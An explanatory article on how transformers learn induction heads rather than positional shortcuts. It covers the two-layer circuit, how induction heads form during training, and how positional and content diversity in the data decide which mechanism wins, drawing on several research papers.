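# Training data diversity, induction heads and positional shortcuts in transformers

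## What are induction heads and positional shortcuts?

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. When a word appears a second time in a text, the head finds the first occurrence and raises the probability of whatever followed it there. After a story mentions "Aunt Petunia", for example, the next "Aunt" makes "Petunia" more likely. A positional shortcut can produce the same answer more crudely, by copying whatever is at a fixed place in the sequence. It works only as long as the right answer keeps appearing in that place.

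A transformer can learn either an induction head or a positional shortcut from examples, and on some training data both always give the right answer. The difference matters when the model receives text laid out differently from its training text, because positional shortcuts usually fail on such text while induction heads still work. One explanation for which mechanism a model learns is that diverse training data favour induction heads, although "diverse" can refer to several largely unrelated properties.

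### Tokens, attention and position

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 or more tokens. The model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers learned in training. Each layer of the network then adds its results to the vector at every position in the sequence. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

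Information moves between positions only through attention. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at position i with the key at every position j up to and including i:

a(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j)/√d) / Σ exp(q(i)·k(m)/√d), summing over m from 1 to i

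Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The product q(i)·k(j) is large when the query and key point the same way, and the exponentials turn these products into weights that add up to 1. The head averages the values using those weights, multiplies the result by one more matrix and adds it to the vector at position i. Because queries and keys determine where the information comes from and values determine what it is, a head can pick out a position by one property and copy a different property from it. Induction heads depend on this ability.

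The formula does not depend on token order, so a single attention layer working on bare token embeddings would make the same prediction if someone shuffled every token except the last. Transformers therefore usually have a position encoding. An absolute encoding gives each position its own vector and combines it with the token's embedding. A relative encoding makes the attention score depend on the distance between two positions. In the rotary version, for example, the model rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so their product depends on position only through the difference between the two angles.

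A transformer with absolute position encodings can still learn to attend by relative position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that if absolute position vectors follow sine waves, moving a fixed number of places amounts to a rotation. A head can learn that rotation to attend a fixed distance back. Their one-layer models, which used absolute encodings, developed a few heads that chose where to attend mainly by relative position, including one that attended to either the current token or the one before it.

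### The two-layer circuit

Elhage and colleagues were also the first to describe induction heads, in small transformers made of two attention layers and little else. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then gave a definition that also works for larger models, and looked for the heads there.

If the pattern in the sequence "x A B y z A" repeats, the next token is B. The obvious way to predict it is to attend from the last A to B and copy B. But a single head scores position 3 using only the vectors at positions 3 and 6, and the embedding at position 3 contains B's identity and perhaps its position, but not the token before it. B is the right token because A comes just before it, and that information is at position 2. Olsson and colleagues give this as the reason the circuit needs two heads in different layers. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025),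 in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, note one exception from theoretical work, a single layer with exponentially larger vectors, which is impractical.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. It writes the copy into a part of the vector separate from the current token's identity, so each position holds the identities of both tokens.

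| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | A | B | y | z | A |
| Mark from the previous-token head | none | after x | after A | after B | after y | after z |

At position 6, the induction head in the second layer forms its query from the current token, A. It forms its keys only from the marks. The query for A therefore matches the key at position 3, which is marked "after A", and most of the attention goes there. The value comes from the token at position 3, which is B, so the head raises the logit for B at position 6 and the model predicts B. If A had not occurred before, no key would match. In the models that Elhage and colleagues examined, the head then attends to a special start token and contributes almost nothing.

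These steps work the same way for any pair of tokens. One-layer models also copy, but less well. Elhage and colleagues found that ten of the twelve heads in one such model did a good deal of copying, and that these heads attended to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, based on the statistics of the training text. Those statistics don't help with random tokens, but the two-layer circuit still works on them. Elhage and colleagues checked this by running a model on a random sequence repeated three times.

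The general mechanism also relies partly on position, since its previous-token head attends one place back whatever the tokens are. Elhage and colleagues mention a second way to build an induction head that relies more on position and is possible in models whose vectors contain position embeddings. Roughly, one head finds the earlier A and fetches its position, and a later head attends one place further on. Unlike a positional shortcut, which never matches tokens, both versions depend on a match between tokens to choose where to copy from.

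In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported how closely trained heads follow this description. His group took two-layer models, replaced a head's learned attention pattern with an idealised one, and compared the change in loss (the model's prediction error) with the change from removing the head. For the previous-token head, exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, a simple rule that attends to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%. Adding matches of two tokens, where an earlier "A B C" leads to C after a later "A B", recovered another 10%. This leaves about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained, though the fuzzy matching of similar tokens that Scherlis also reports may account for part of it.

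Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, still describe the two-layer case in the original terms. For larger models, they think the computation is easier to understand as spread across many interacting features (structures in the model's vectors that correspond to concepts) than as the work of isolated heads. In their account, larger models still work on the same principle, passing context from layer to layer and using it to retrieve the token that followed an earlier copy of the current stretch of tokens.

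### Measuring an induction head

The weights of a large model are hard to interpret directly, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). In practice, heads show these properties to varying degrees, but a clear group shows both far more strongly than chance would produce.

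The prefix-matching score puts a number on the first property. Aoyama and colleagues take a block of n random tokens and repeat it once. For each position i in the second copy, the correct place to attend is i − (n − 1), and the score is the average attention that the head pays to it:

score = (1/n) · Σ a(i, i − n + 1), summing over i from n + 1 to 2n

With the block "p q r", the sequence is "p q r p q r". The second p should attend to the first q, the second q to the first r, and the second r to the second p, which came right after the first r. If the attention weights on those three tokens are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8. Aoyama and colleagues normally use n = 50, where a head that spreads its attention evenly would score below 0.02. Olsson and colleagues used four copies of a 25-token block, left out the most and least common tokens, and averaged over ten such sequences.

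The test uses random tokens to exclude heads that merely attend to plausible continuations. The score still has two weaknesses. First, it does not measure copying. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a small number of heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores, which their definition excludes. Second, with n fixed at 50, the correct position is always 49 back, so a head that attended 49 positions back regardless of the tokens would score a perfect 1. Such a head would be of little use on ordinary text, where repeats occur at many different distances. The concern is more serious for a model trained on artificial sequences with regular gaps, and measuring with blocks of several different lengths would address it.

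### The same answer by position

In "x A B y z A", the last A is at position 6 and B is at position 3. The rule "copy the token halfway back" therefore also gives B, without matching any tokens. If every training sequence has this layout and only the tokens change, a model that copies from the halfway position is always right, and so is a model with an induction head.

Now move A and B one place to the right, which gives "x y A B z A". The halfway rule still picks position 3, which now holds A, so the prediction is wrong. In the other model, the previous-token head writes "after A" at position 4 and the induction head attends there, so the prediction is B as before.

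Different positional rules can fit the same layout. On the original sequence, "copy token 3", "copy the token three places back" and "copy from halfway" all give B. Adding a token in front, as in "w x A B y z A", breaks the first rule, but the second still gives B. The position encoding probably affects which rule a model learns most easily, since "token 3" is simple to express with absolute encodings and "three places back" with relative ones.

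*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a copying task built around the halfway rule. A special trigger token appears twice, each time after ℓ irrelevant tokens. The second trigger is then at position T = 2ℓ + 3 and the answer is at ℓ + 2, which always equals (T + 1)/2. For ℓ = 10, the second trigger is at position 23 and the answer is at position 12.

Accuracy on the training data cannot distinguish the two mechanisms, because both produce the same outputs on every training sequence. Collecting more sequences of the same kind does not help, nor does testing on held-out data from the same distribution, which shares the same layout. Distinguishing the mechanisms requires sequences on which the two rules disagree, and these must have a structure that did not occur in training. Testing on such sequences is an out-of-distribution (OOD) test. Kawata and colleagues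 train only on sequences with two equal gaps, and use a strict OOD test in which a model counts as generalising only if it gives the right answer for every pair of gap lengths, equal or not, that fits within the maximum length. The halfway rule can therefore reach 100% accuracy in training and still fail this test.

Passing such a test rules out the shortcuts that the test sequences break. It does not prove that an induction head produced the answers, so researchers also inspect attention patterns and remove heads to see what changes. Induction heads can also make mistakes. If B followed A once and C followed it another time, the rule "copy what came after A" has no single answer. Olsson and colleagues say only that the mechanism can work on unfamiliar data as long as local patterns early in a text are representative of later ones.

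### Context, weights and three kinds of diversity

Induction heads and positional shortcuts both take their answer from the model's current input. They are forms of in-context learning, which means using information in the input to make a prediction without changing the model's weights. With in-weights learning, the model instead stores an association in its weights during training and recalls it later. A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" is normally recalling the answer from its weights. If a text has just introduced an invented country and named its capital, the model can only get the name from the context.

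"In-context learning" has a broad and a narrow meaning. Olsson and colleagues use the broad one, which is how much a model's predictions improve as a text goes on. They measure it as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. The narrow meaning is few-shot learning, where a prompt contains a few worked examples of a task. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in the broad sense. Their evidence is strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mainly correlational for large ones. The link between induction heads and few-shot learning is more doubtful. Aoyama and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Yin and Steinhardt that a different set of heads, "function vector heads", drives few-shot learning.

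A model can therefore get the right answer in training without an induction head in at least three ways. It can read from a fixed position, recall an association from its weights, or reproduce a memorised training text. Each relies on a different kind of sameness in the data, and people use the word "diversity" for the absence of any one of these kinds.

Positional variety means that the positions of the relevant tokens, and the distances between them, change from one training sequence to the next. This might discourage reading by position, because no simple positional rule fits both a sequence with the answer halfway back and one with the answer near the start. Kawata and colleagues study a weaker kind of positional variety, in which the sequences differ in length but the two gaps within each sequence stay equal. The halfway rule is then correct on all the training data, so this variety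 can only work by making the rule harder to learn than the alternative.

Variety of content is the number of different tokens, classes, associations or tasks in the data, and more of it might discourage the model from recalling answers from its weights. The model can store the pair AB in its weights and ignore the context if B follows A in every training sequence, but if the token after A changes from sequence to sequence, it can only find the answer earlier in the sequence.

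The last kind concerns how often the same document recurs in the training set. A model that trains on one page hundreds of times may learn to continue it from memory, and removing the duplicates might discourage that. Induction heads depend instead on repetition within a document, because they have nothing to copy unless tokens recur in the same sequence. A training set with no duplicate documents can still contain many of these internal repeats.

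These properties can vary independently. A dataset could contain a million distinct sequences, each with a new random pair A and B, but always place B halfway back. Despite the varied content, a model could then get every answer right by reading the token halfway back. If the positions varied but A and B were the same in every sequence, reading by position would fail, but a model could get every answer right by storing that one pair in its weights.

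## How does an induction head form during training?

Induction heads tend to form suddenly. A model first learns to use its context crudely, for example by giving some probability to every candidate answer in the context. Its error then barely falls for a while before dropping quickly, probably because each part of the circuit is of little use without the others, so each improves slowly until the rest have begun to work.

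### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, tracking their heads' prefix-matching scores and the models' gain from context, which is how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, both measures jumped between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, which was 1–2% of the way through for the large models. The gain from context rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, which means the model gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. The gain then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training, and it was about the same in models of many sizes. One-layer models never developed induction heads or gained much from context.

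The change also shows in the overall loss. A loss curve normally falls more and more slowly, but in this window it briefly falls faster, leaving a visible bump. Most individual abilities are far too small to leave such a mark, because the loss averages over many thousands of tokens. Olsson and colleagues also looked at single tokens in the opening of a Harry Potter book. During the window, the model got better at completing "Dursleys", a name that recurs in the passage. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". One passage is only anecdotal evidence, but a head that copies earlier continuations would produce both effects.

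The window did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and some small models went through the same transition on a different dataset. All the other models read the same tokens in the same order, so the 2.5-billion-token figure may not apply to other training runs. Aoyama and colleagues later fitted a formula for when the heads form in language models. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a language model's loss on one piece of training data would change if another piece were given more weight. They report that this influence shifts suddenly for tokens in induction patterns, at points that match known transitions in training.

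None of this shows that induction heads cause the gain from context. The window could instead be when a model learns to combine its layers in general, which would make induction heads and several other mechanisms possible at once. The timing is also less precise for the large models, which had only 15 snapshots each.

### The smeared-key experiment

Olsson and colleagues tested the causal claim by changing the architecture so that induction heads became easier to build. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at every position with the key at the position before:

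k′(j) = r·k(j) + (1 − r)·k(j − 1)

Each head learns its own r, between 0 and 1. In the earlier sequence "x A B y z A", if r is close to 0, position 3 has the key of A, but its value still comes from B. The query from the last A therefore matches position 3, and the head copies B without relying on an earlier layer.

With this change, one-layer models learned to use their context, and models with two or more layers did so earlier. So one-layer models had lacked information about the previous token during matching, and the same lack had delayed learning in deeper models. The result also counts against the idea that the gain comes from combining layers in general, because a one-layer model has no layers to combine.

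The smeared-key result is weaker evidence that induction heads alone are responsible for the gain from context, because a smeared key gives every head access to the preceding token, which might help other mechanisms too. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain, but they allow that bigger models may also use other mechanisms or switch mechanisms later in training. They had more direct evidence for small attention-only models, where removing the induction heads from a trained model removed almost all of the gain. They could not run the same test on their full-scale models, so the evidence there is mostly correlational.

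### Why one layer is not enough

A single head cannot match on a token's predecessor, and Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that even a layer with many heads must be very large to solve the task. For a single layer to solve it on every input of n tokens, the product hmp must grow at least in proportion to n, where h is the number of heads, m is the length of the vectors and p is the number of bits in each number. Two layers can solve it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector length and precision that grows only with the logarithm of n, provided that the vocabulary has no more than n tokens.

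The proof turns the transformer into a way for two people to communicate. Alice holds k bits, f₁ to f_k, and Bob holds a number i between 1 and k. Alice sends one message, after which Bob must name the bit f_i. She does not know which bit he wants, so her message needs at least k bits. Now put their information into one sequence:

e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … e_k f_k ?

Bob sets e_i to "?" and his other tokens to 0. The final "?" has then occurred once before, directly before f_i, so f_i is the answer to the induction task. In a one-layer model, a head's output at the last position is a weighted average, and each token's weight depends only on that token, its position and the final "?". Alice can therefore compute her tokens' contribution without seeing Bob's tokens, and send it in a number of bits proportional to hmp. Bob adds his tokens' contribution and gets the answer. If hmp were much smaller than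 k, they would have solved the problem with fewer bits than it requires.

This argument fails when there is a second layer. After the first layer, the vector at f_i can contain information about e_i, so Alice can no longer compute her contribution alone.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), which shows how to construct transformers for particular tasks, still cites this limit as the reason its induction heads need more than one layer. But the limit concerns how hmp must grow with input length, and ordinary models already have a large hmp. A layer with 12 heads, vectors of 768 entries and 16-bit numbers has an hmp of about 147,000, so the theorem does not rule out its handling a text of 1,000 tokens. The failure of one-layer models in training is separate evidence, and it occurs at much smaller scales than the theorem covers.

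The theorem also doesn't explain how training finds the two-layer solution. Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss at that moment. At first, no later head reads the marks that a previous-token head writes, and an induction head has nothing to match without those marks. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) assume that neither head lowers the loss by itself, which makes it hard to see why either would start to form.

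### Weight matrices as associative memories

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, offered an answer using a task that mixes general knowledge with information found only in the context. Their sequences mostly follow the letter-pair statistics of a small Shakespeare text with 65 different characters. But within a sequence, each of a few trigger characters always has the same follower, which the researchers redraw for every sequence. A model can learn the Shakespeare statistics in its weights, but it has to find a trigger's follower in the context. The triggers matter because sequences made from pair statistics alone often lack consistent repeated patterns. According to *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024), this lack prevents an induction head from emerging.

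After a trigger's first appearance, a two-layer model predicted the token that followed it with over 99% accuracy when all sequences used the same triggers, and 95% when the triggers varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%. The induction head trained on fixed triggers responded only to those triggers, while the one trained on varying triggers responded to every repeated token.

To explain how the circuit forms, Bietti and colleagues treat each weight matrix as an associative memory, a store of paired vectors:

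W = Σ α(i, j) · v(j) u(i)ᵀ

The outer product v(j)u(i)ᵀ is a matrix that turns an input vector u(i) of length 1 into the output vector v(j), and turns any vector at right angles to u(i) into zero. A sum of outer products can therefore store many pairs in one matrix, with α(i, j) as the strength of each, as long as the vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. Random vectors with many entries meet this condition. For example, two random vectors of length 1 with 1,000 entries typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in absolute value.

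Gradient descent builds memories of this kind without any special design. In the simplest case, where one matrix maps an input token to a prediction, the gradient is a sum of outer products, one for each pair of input and output tokens. The weight on each pair is the model's probability for that output minus its true probability, so each training step strengthens the pairs whose probability is too low and weakens those whose probability is too high.

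Bietti and colleagues froze the embeddings and several other matrices at random values, so that the circuit depended on only three memories. The first layer's attention matrix has to pair each position with the one before it. The second layer's attention matrix has to pair A with the mark "after A", and the second layer's output matrix has to pair the head's representation of B with a prediction of B. A separate feed-forward matrix, which works on each position alone, can store the Shakespeare statistics.

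The model learned the Shakespeare statistics first because they depend only on the current character. It then built the induction head backwards from the output. The output matrix learned its associations while attention was still spread evenly over the context, and then the attention matrices learned which positions to attend to. Uniform attention returns an average of everything so far, which contains some of the right answer, so the output matrix can improve before either attention pattern exists. Once it has improved, better attention starts to improve the model's predictions.

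In 2024, *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* described similar stages in models trained on sequences where each token depends on the one before, with probabilities that differ between sequences. The models began with uniform predictions, then used the frequencies of single tokens in the context, and then switched rapidly to the frequencies of pairs. The paper also reports evidence that the single-token solution, which is only partly right, delays the switch to pairs. This is a reason to expect that positional shortcuts can delay induction heads as well.

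### Fixing parts of the circuit during training

Singh and colleagues used "clamping" to test which parts the rest depend on, since observing the order of events does not show this. From the start of training, they replaced the output of one part of the model with what a finished circuit would compute there. The rest of the model then trained as though that part were already in place.

In one experiment, each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a query image from one of the two classes. The experimenters chose the labels at random for each sequence from a set of five, so the model had to get the answer from the context. Accuracy first settled at about 50%, because the model put equal weight on the two labels in the context. After a long plateau, accuracy rose to 99.99%, and the model also worked on new classes and new label pairs.

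A simplified version of the toy model in the paper shows where such a plateau can come from. Suppose three numbers a, b and c have to multiply to 1, with a loss of ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then increases a at the rate bc(1 − abc). That rate is about 0.01 when all three are 0.1 and about 0.22 when all three are 0.5, so progress is slow while they are small and speeds up as they grow. If b and c are fixed at 1, the rate is 1 − a, so learning is fast from the beginning and there is no plateau.

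Singh and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a network with a single second-layer head. They divided the circuit into the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label to the output.

| Part clamped from the start | Part left to learn | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole circuit | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
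| Attention pattern of the previous-token head | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | A small plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | A more nearly smooth decline |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | A smooth decline with no plateau |

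Sudden drops appeared when at least two of the three parts had to develop together, as in the toy model. Copying mattered more than earlier work had assumed, as most explanations had focused on how the head finds the right token. A perfect previous-token attention pattern made little difference while the model still had to learn how to use it.

More variety in the data delayed the drop in loss. Adding image classes made matching slower to learn but not copying, while adding labels slowed only copying. Varied content can therefore delay the formation of an induction head, even if it also makes the model less likely to learn other solutions.

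All eight second-layer heads in the full network behaved somewhat like induction heads. Removing the strongest reduced accuracy by only about 1%, because the others compensated. Each head could also learn the task as the only one in the second layer, though the drop in loss then came later. The extra heads seem to speed up training without being necessary, so a real model may form several overlapping circuits at the same time.

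### From thousands of weights to three quantities

Most mathematical accounts before 2025 analysed models trained in prearranged stages, whereas ordinary training updates all the weights together. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyses simultaneous training. Its model reads N item-label pairs, then one of the items again, and has to output that item's label. The model has two attention layers with one head each, and a final output matrix. Each layer appends its result to the existing vector, which keeps the two separate.

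Each item-label pair gets a random position vector. The item has this vector unchanged, and the label has it with its two halves swapped, so a head can learn to link each label to its item.

If the vectors have D entries, the model has 28D² weights, or 28,672 for D = 32. Muşat and colleagues proved that 19 numbers are enough to describe all these weights at every point in training, whatever D and N are. The proof assumes that the weights start at zero, that each step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that the data have no preferred direction. Rotating or reflecting all the items and labels then changes neither the data distribution nor, as a result, the average gradient.

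Very few matrices satisfy that condition. In the block of weights that connects items to items, flipping the sign of one coordinate also flips the sign of the off-diagonal entries that involve it. The condition requires these entries to stay the same, so they must be zero. Swapping two coordinates swaps their diagonal entries, so those must be equal. The whole block is therefore a single number times the identity matrix. Blocks for position vectors can also contain a multiple of the half-swapping matrix, which adds a second number. In total, there are 3 numbers for the first layer, 12 for the second and 4 for the output. The weights start in this form and each update preserves it, so they keep it throughout training. Ordinary training on random batches does not meet the assumption about average gradients, but it still ended with weights of this form.

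Only three of the 19 numbers grew large, and together they make up an induction head:

- α sets how strongly each label attends to the item just before it, which is the job of the previous-token head.
- β sets how strongly the query attends to a label that has picked up the matching item.
- γ sets how strongly the model outputs the label that it has retrieved.

The researchers then trained the model again with the other 16 numbers held at zero. The induction head formed in much the same way and slightly faster, so those 16 numbers had not been helping it form. Muşat and colleagues note that their three numbers correspond to those in the description of an induction head in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (2023). That earlier work put the numbers into the attention scores by hand.

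With only three numbers to follow, it is possible to write down how the parts depend on one another. Suppose that the input vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles, and that the query always repeats the last item. The share of attention that goes to the correct label is then

s / (s + 2N − 1), where s = exp(β·e^α / (e^α + 2N − 2))

With N = 8, an untrained model (α = β = 0) gives the correct label 1/16 of its attention, or about 6%. Raising α to 5 while β stays at 0 leaves this share unchanged, because no later head uses what the first layer has retrieved. Raising β to 5 while α stays at 0 increases it slightly, to 8.5%. With both at 5, the share is about 87%.

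This asymmetry explains the order of formation. Muşat and colleagues treat a quantity as emerged once it reaches 1/2, and prove that for long enough contexts γ always emerges first, then β, then α. While attention is still evenly spread, the correct label makes up 1/(2N) of what the head retrieves, so γ can grow immediately at a rate proportional to 1/N. Once γ has emerged, attending to the correct label improves the prediction. Each label already contains a weak trace of its own item from the untrained first layer, but that trace is also proportional to 1/N, so β grows at a rate proportional to 1/N².

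The previous-token quantity α depends on β even more directly, since its growth rate is the growth rate of β multiplied by β(2N − 2)/(e^α + 2N − 2). When N is large, that factor is close to β, so α grows roughly as β²/2. α is only about 0.125 when β passes 1/2, and it reaches 1/2 when β is near 1. The weak signal that untrained attention lets through is thus enough to start the circuit forming, even though it looks as though neither head could start without the other.

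Because γ takes time proportional to N and the other two take time proportional to N², the whole induction head takes time proportional to N² to form. Once N is large, doubling the number of pairs makes formation take about four times as long, and training runs with different values of N followed the predicted curve. Muşat and colleagues suggest that text in which repeated items come close together could speed up formation by shortening the context that matters, but they did not test this.

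### Common ground and shared simplifications

The 2025 analysis supports the main point of the older account from Bietti and colleagues, that an induction head forms from the output backwards, even though one group froze much of the model and the other trained all of a simplified model at once. The clamping experiments by Singh and colleagues also indicate that the sudden drop in loss comes from parts that need each other, but they do not establish the same order. They also showed that adding more possible labels delayed copying, which the three-number model cannot reproduce. Symmetry in that model reduces all the associations between labels and outputs to the single number γ, so the loss depends only on α, β, γ and N, and not on the number of possible labels.

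All three accounts concern two-layer models trained on short artificial sequences, and the two mathematical ones also start from frozen random matrices or zero weights. A language model has many layers, learns its embeddings at the same time, and has much more to predict. The quadratic growth with context length may not carry over to ordinary text, because that result measures length in item-label pairs.

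For positional shortcuts, the most important simplification is in the data. In the proof about formation times, the correct label always comes directly before the query, so copying the previous token would always give the right answer. The only reason the model cannot learn this rule is that its position vectors are random and carry no information about position. Singh and colleagues put the correct label in either of two places, which limits a fixed-position rule to about 50% accuracy. These results therefore explain how an induction head forms when no positional rule can solve the task, but not what gradient descent does when one can.

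## Why does gradient descent favour one mechanism, and how much variety is enough?

When two mechanisms fit the training data equally well, gradient descent can build both at once, and the stronger one determines the model's answers. In the copying task of Kawata and colleagues, the model has to learn the halfway shortcut separately for each sequence length, so training on many lengths leaves each piece of the shortcut weak. The induction rule is the same at every length, so every training sequence strengthens it. With enough different lengths, the induction rule ends up stronger than the shortcut, even though the shortcut would still give the right answer on all the training data.

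Kawata and colleagues proved a version of this. The main part of their argument needs only basic algebra, because they simplify the model until every weight has a plain meaning.

### A model with readable weights

With a gap length of ℓ = 3, a training sequence for the copying task looks like this, where w is the trigger and o the answer:

a b c w o d e f w

The answer is at position ℓ + 2 = 5 and the final trigger at T = 2ℓ + 3 = 9.

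The model has a single attention layer. The vector at each position encodes the position number, the token there and the token just before it, each as a list of zeros with a single 1. In the example, the vector at position 5 encodes "position 5, token o, preceded by w", and the vector at position 6 encodes "position 6, token d, preceded by o". Because the input already includes the preceding token, the model doesn't need a previous-token head, and one layer is enough for an induction head.

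The final position's attention score for position j is x(j)ᵀ W x(T), where W is a single matrix, x(j) is the vector at position j, and T is the final position. Since the vectors contain only zeros and ones, each entry of W is a score for one pair of facts, such as "the sequence ends at position 9" and "this is position 5". The score for position j is the sum of the entries whose two facts are both true.

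All weights start at zero. Training consists of one large gradient step on the output matrix, which turns the retrieved vector into a prediction, and then one large step on W.

### What the two steps write into the weights

With all weights at zero, the model spreads its attention evenly and gives every token the same probability. The gradient step on the output matrix links whatever is in the context to the correct prediction. The answer o appears in two recorded facts, as the token at position ℓ + 2 and as the preceding token at ℓ + 3. After this step, both raise the logit for o equally.

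More attention to positions ℓ + 2 and ℓ + 3 would now improve the prediction. A small increase ε in one position's score raises its share of attention by about ε/T and takes that share from the other positions. So the step on W adds, for each sequence, an amount proportional to

(1/T) · [x(ℓ + 2) + x(ℓ + 3) − 2x̄] · x(T)ᵀ

where x̄ is the average of all the vectors in the sequence. The x̄ term is smaller than the others by a factor of about T, so the leading terms leave it out.

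The step averages this over the training data. Irrelevant tokens and answers vary from sequence to sequence, so with a large vocabulary their contributions are negligible. The position numbers and the trigger remain. Let q(ℓ) be the share of training sequences with gap length ℓ, and let n be the number of different trigger tokens, all equally common. Define

s(ℓ) = q(ℓ)/T(ℓ), and S = the sum of s(ℓ) over all gap lengths.

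Apart from a factor common to all of them, the entries of W are then:

| Fact about the final position | Fact about the attended position | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| It is position T(ℓ) | It is position ℓ + 2 or ℓ + 3 | s(ℓ) |
| Its token is w | The token before it is w | S/n |
| It is position T(ℓ) | The token before it is w | s(ℓ)/n |
| Its token is w | It is position ℓ + 2 or ℓ + 3 | s(ℓ)/n |

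The first row is the positional shortcut, the second is the induction head, and the last two are cross terms, which link a position to a token.

The first two strengths explain the effect of variety. A sequence with gap 3 strengthens the link from position 9 to position 5, but not the link from position 11 to position 6. If the data contain twice as many gap lengths, each positional link gets about half as many examples. But every sequence with trigger w strengthens the same link from w to "preceded by w", whatever the sequence's length.

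Having more triggers, however, favours the positional shortcut here. Each trigger has its own induction entry, so with n triggers only 1/n of the sequences strengthen each entry. Every sequence strengthens the positional links, because they ignore the tokens. By contrast, in tasks where the alternative to in-context learning is recall from the weights, more classes favour in-context learning.

These strengths are the leading terms of Lemma 11 in Kawata and colleagues' proof. Redoing the algebra with the x̄ term included gives each sequence's contribution an extra factor of 1 − 2/T, which the printed lemma appears to omit. The factor is at least 0.82 for gaps of 4 or more and applies equally to all four kinds of entry, so it changes the numbers slightly but not the argument.

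### Comparing the scores

To separate the two mechanisms, keep the length at 9 but move the first trigger:

a w o b c d e f w

The answer is now at position 3, but the shortcut points to position 5, which holds c. The two positions have the following scores, where s stands for s(3).

- The correct token comes after w. It gets S/n because the final token is w and s/n because the sequence ends at position 9, which makes (S + s)/n.
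- The midpoint gets s because the sequence ends at position 9 and s/n because the final token is w, which makes s(1 + 1/n).

Both scores contain s/n, so the cross terms cancel. The correct token scores higher when S/n is greater than s, or in other words when

s/S < 1/n

Suppose the training gaps are 3 to 8, equally common. If we leave out the common factor q = 1/6, s is 1/9 ≈ 0.111 and S is 1/9 + 1/11 + … + 1/19 ≈ 0.457, so s/S is about 0.24.

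| Number of triggers | Score of the correct token | Score of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.142 | 0.139 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

With a large enough learning rate, the highest-scoring position gets almost all of the attention, so a modest change in the data can switch the mechanism completely.

If all the training sequences have gap 3, then S = s, and the midpoint scores higher whenever there are two or more triggers. With one trigger the scores tie, but the shortcut still wins because position 6 also ties, and its vector records c as the preceding token. The output matrix therefore counts c twice, from positions 5 and 6, and o only once.

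On the original training sequence, the midpoint is the correct position, so all four kinds of entry add to the same score. The model can therefore answer correctly with almost any mixture of the two mechanisms.

Kawata and colleagues looked at the learned matrix in a small model with 16 tokens, two of them triggers. After training on gap 3 alone, the link from position 9 to position 5 was strong and the induction entries were comparatively weak. After training on gaps 3 to 8, the positional links were spread thinly over many pairs of positions, while the induction entries kept their strength and became dominant. The derivation predicts this pattern.

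### Neighbouring positions and the leftmost error

The cancellation of the cross terms is exact only for the two positions in the comparison. Position 6 also gets s(3)(1 + 1/n), because it is one place past the midpoint, and it gets another s(4)/n because it is where the answer was in training sequences with gap 4. To beat position 6, the correct token needs

S > n·s(3) + s(4)

With gaps 3 to 8, this holds for up to three triggers instead of four. When neighbouring gaps are about equally strong, s/S must be below a limit closer to 1/(n + 1) than to 1/n.

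The link from the token w to positions ℓ + 2 and ℓ + 3 also leads to a second kind of mistake. The link applies whenever the final token is w, whatever the sequence length, so a model can favour a position near the start where the answer appeared in training. If all gaps are equally common, the shortest gap has the strongest link because s(ℓ) contains 1/T. In what Kawata and colleagues call the leftmost-position error, the model outputs the token at ℓ_min + 2, where ℓ_min is the shortest training gap. They expect this error mainly when there are few triggers.

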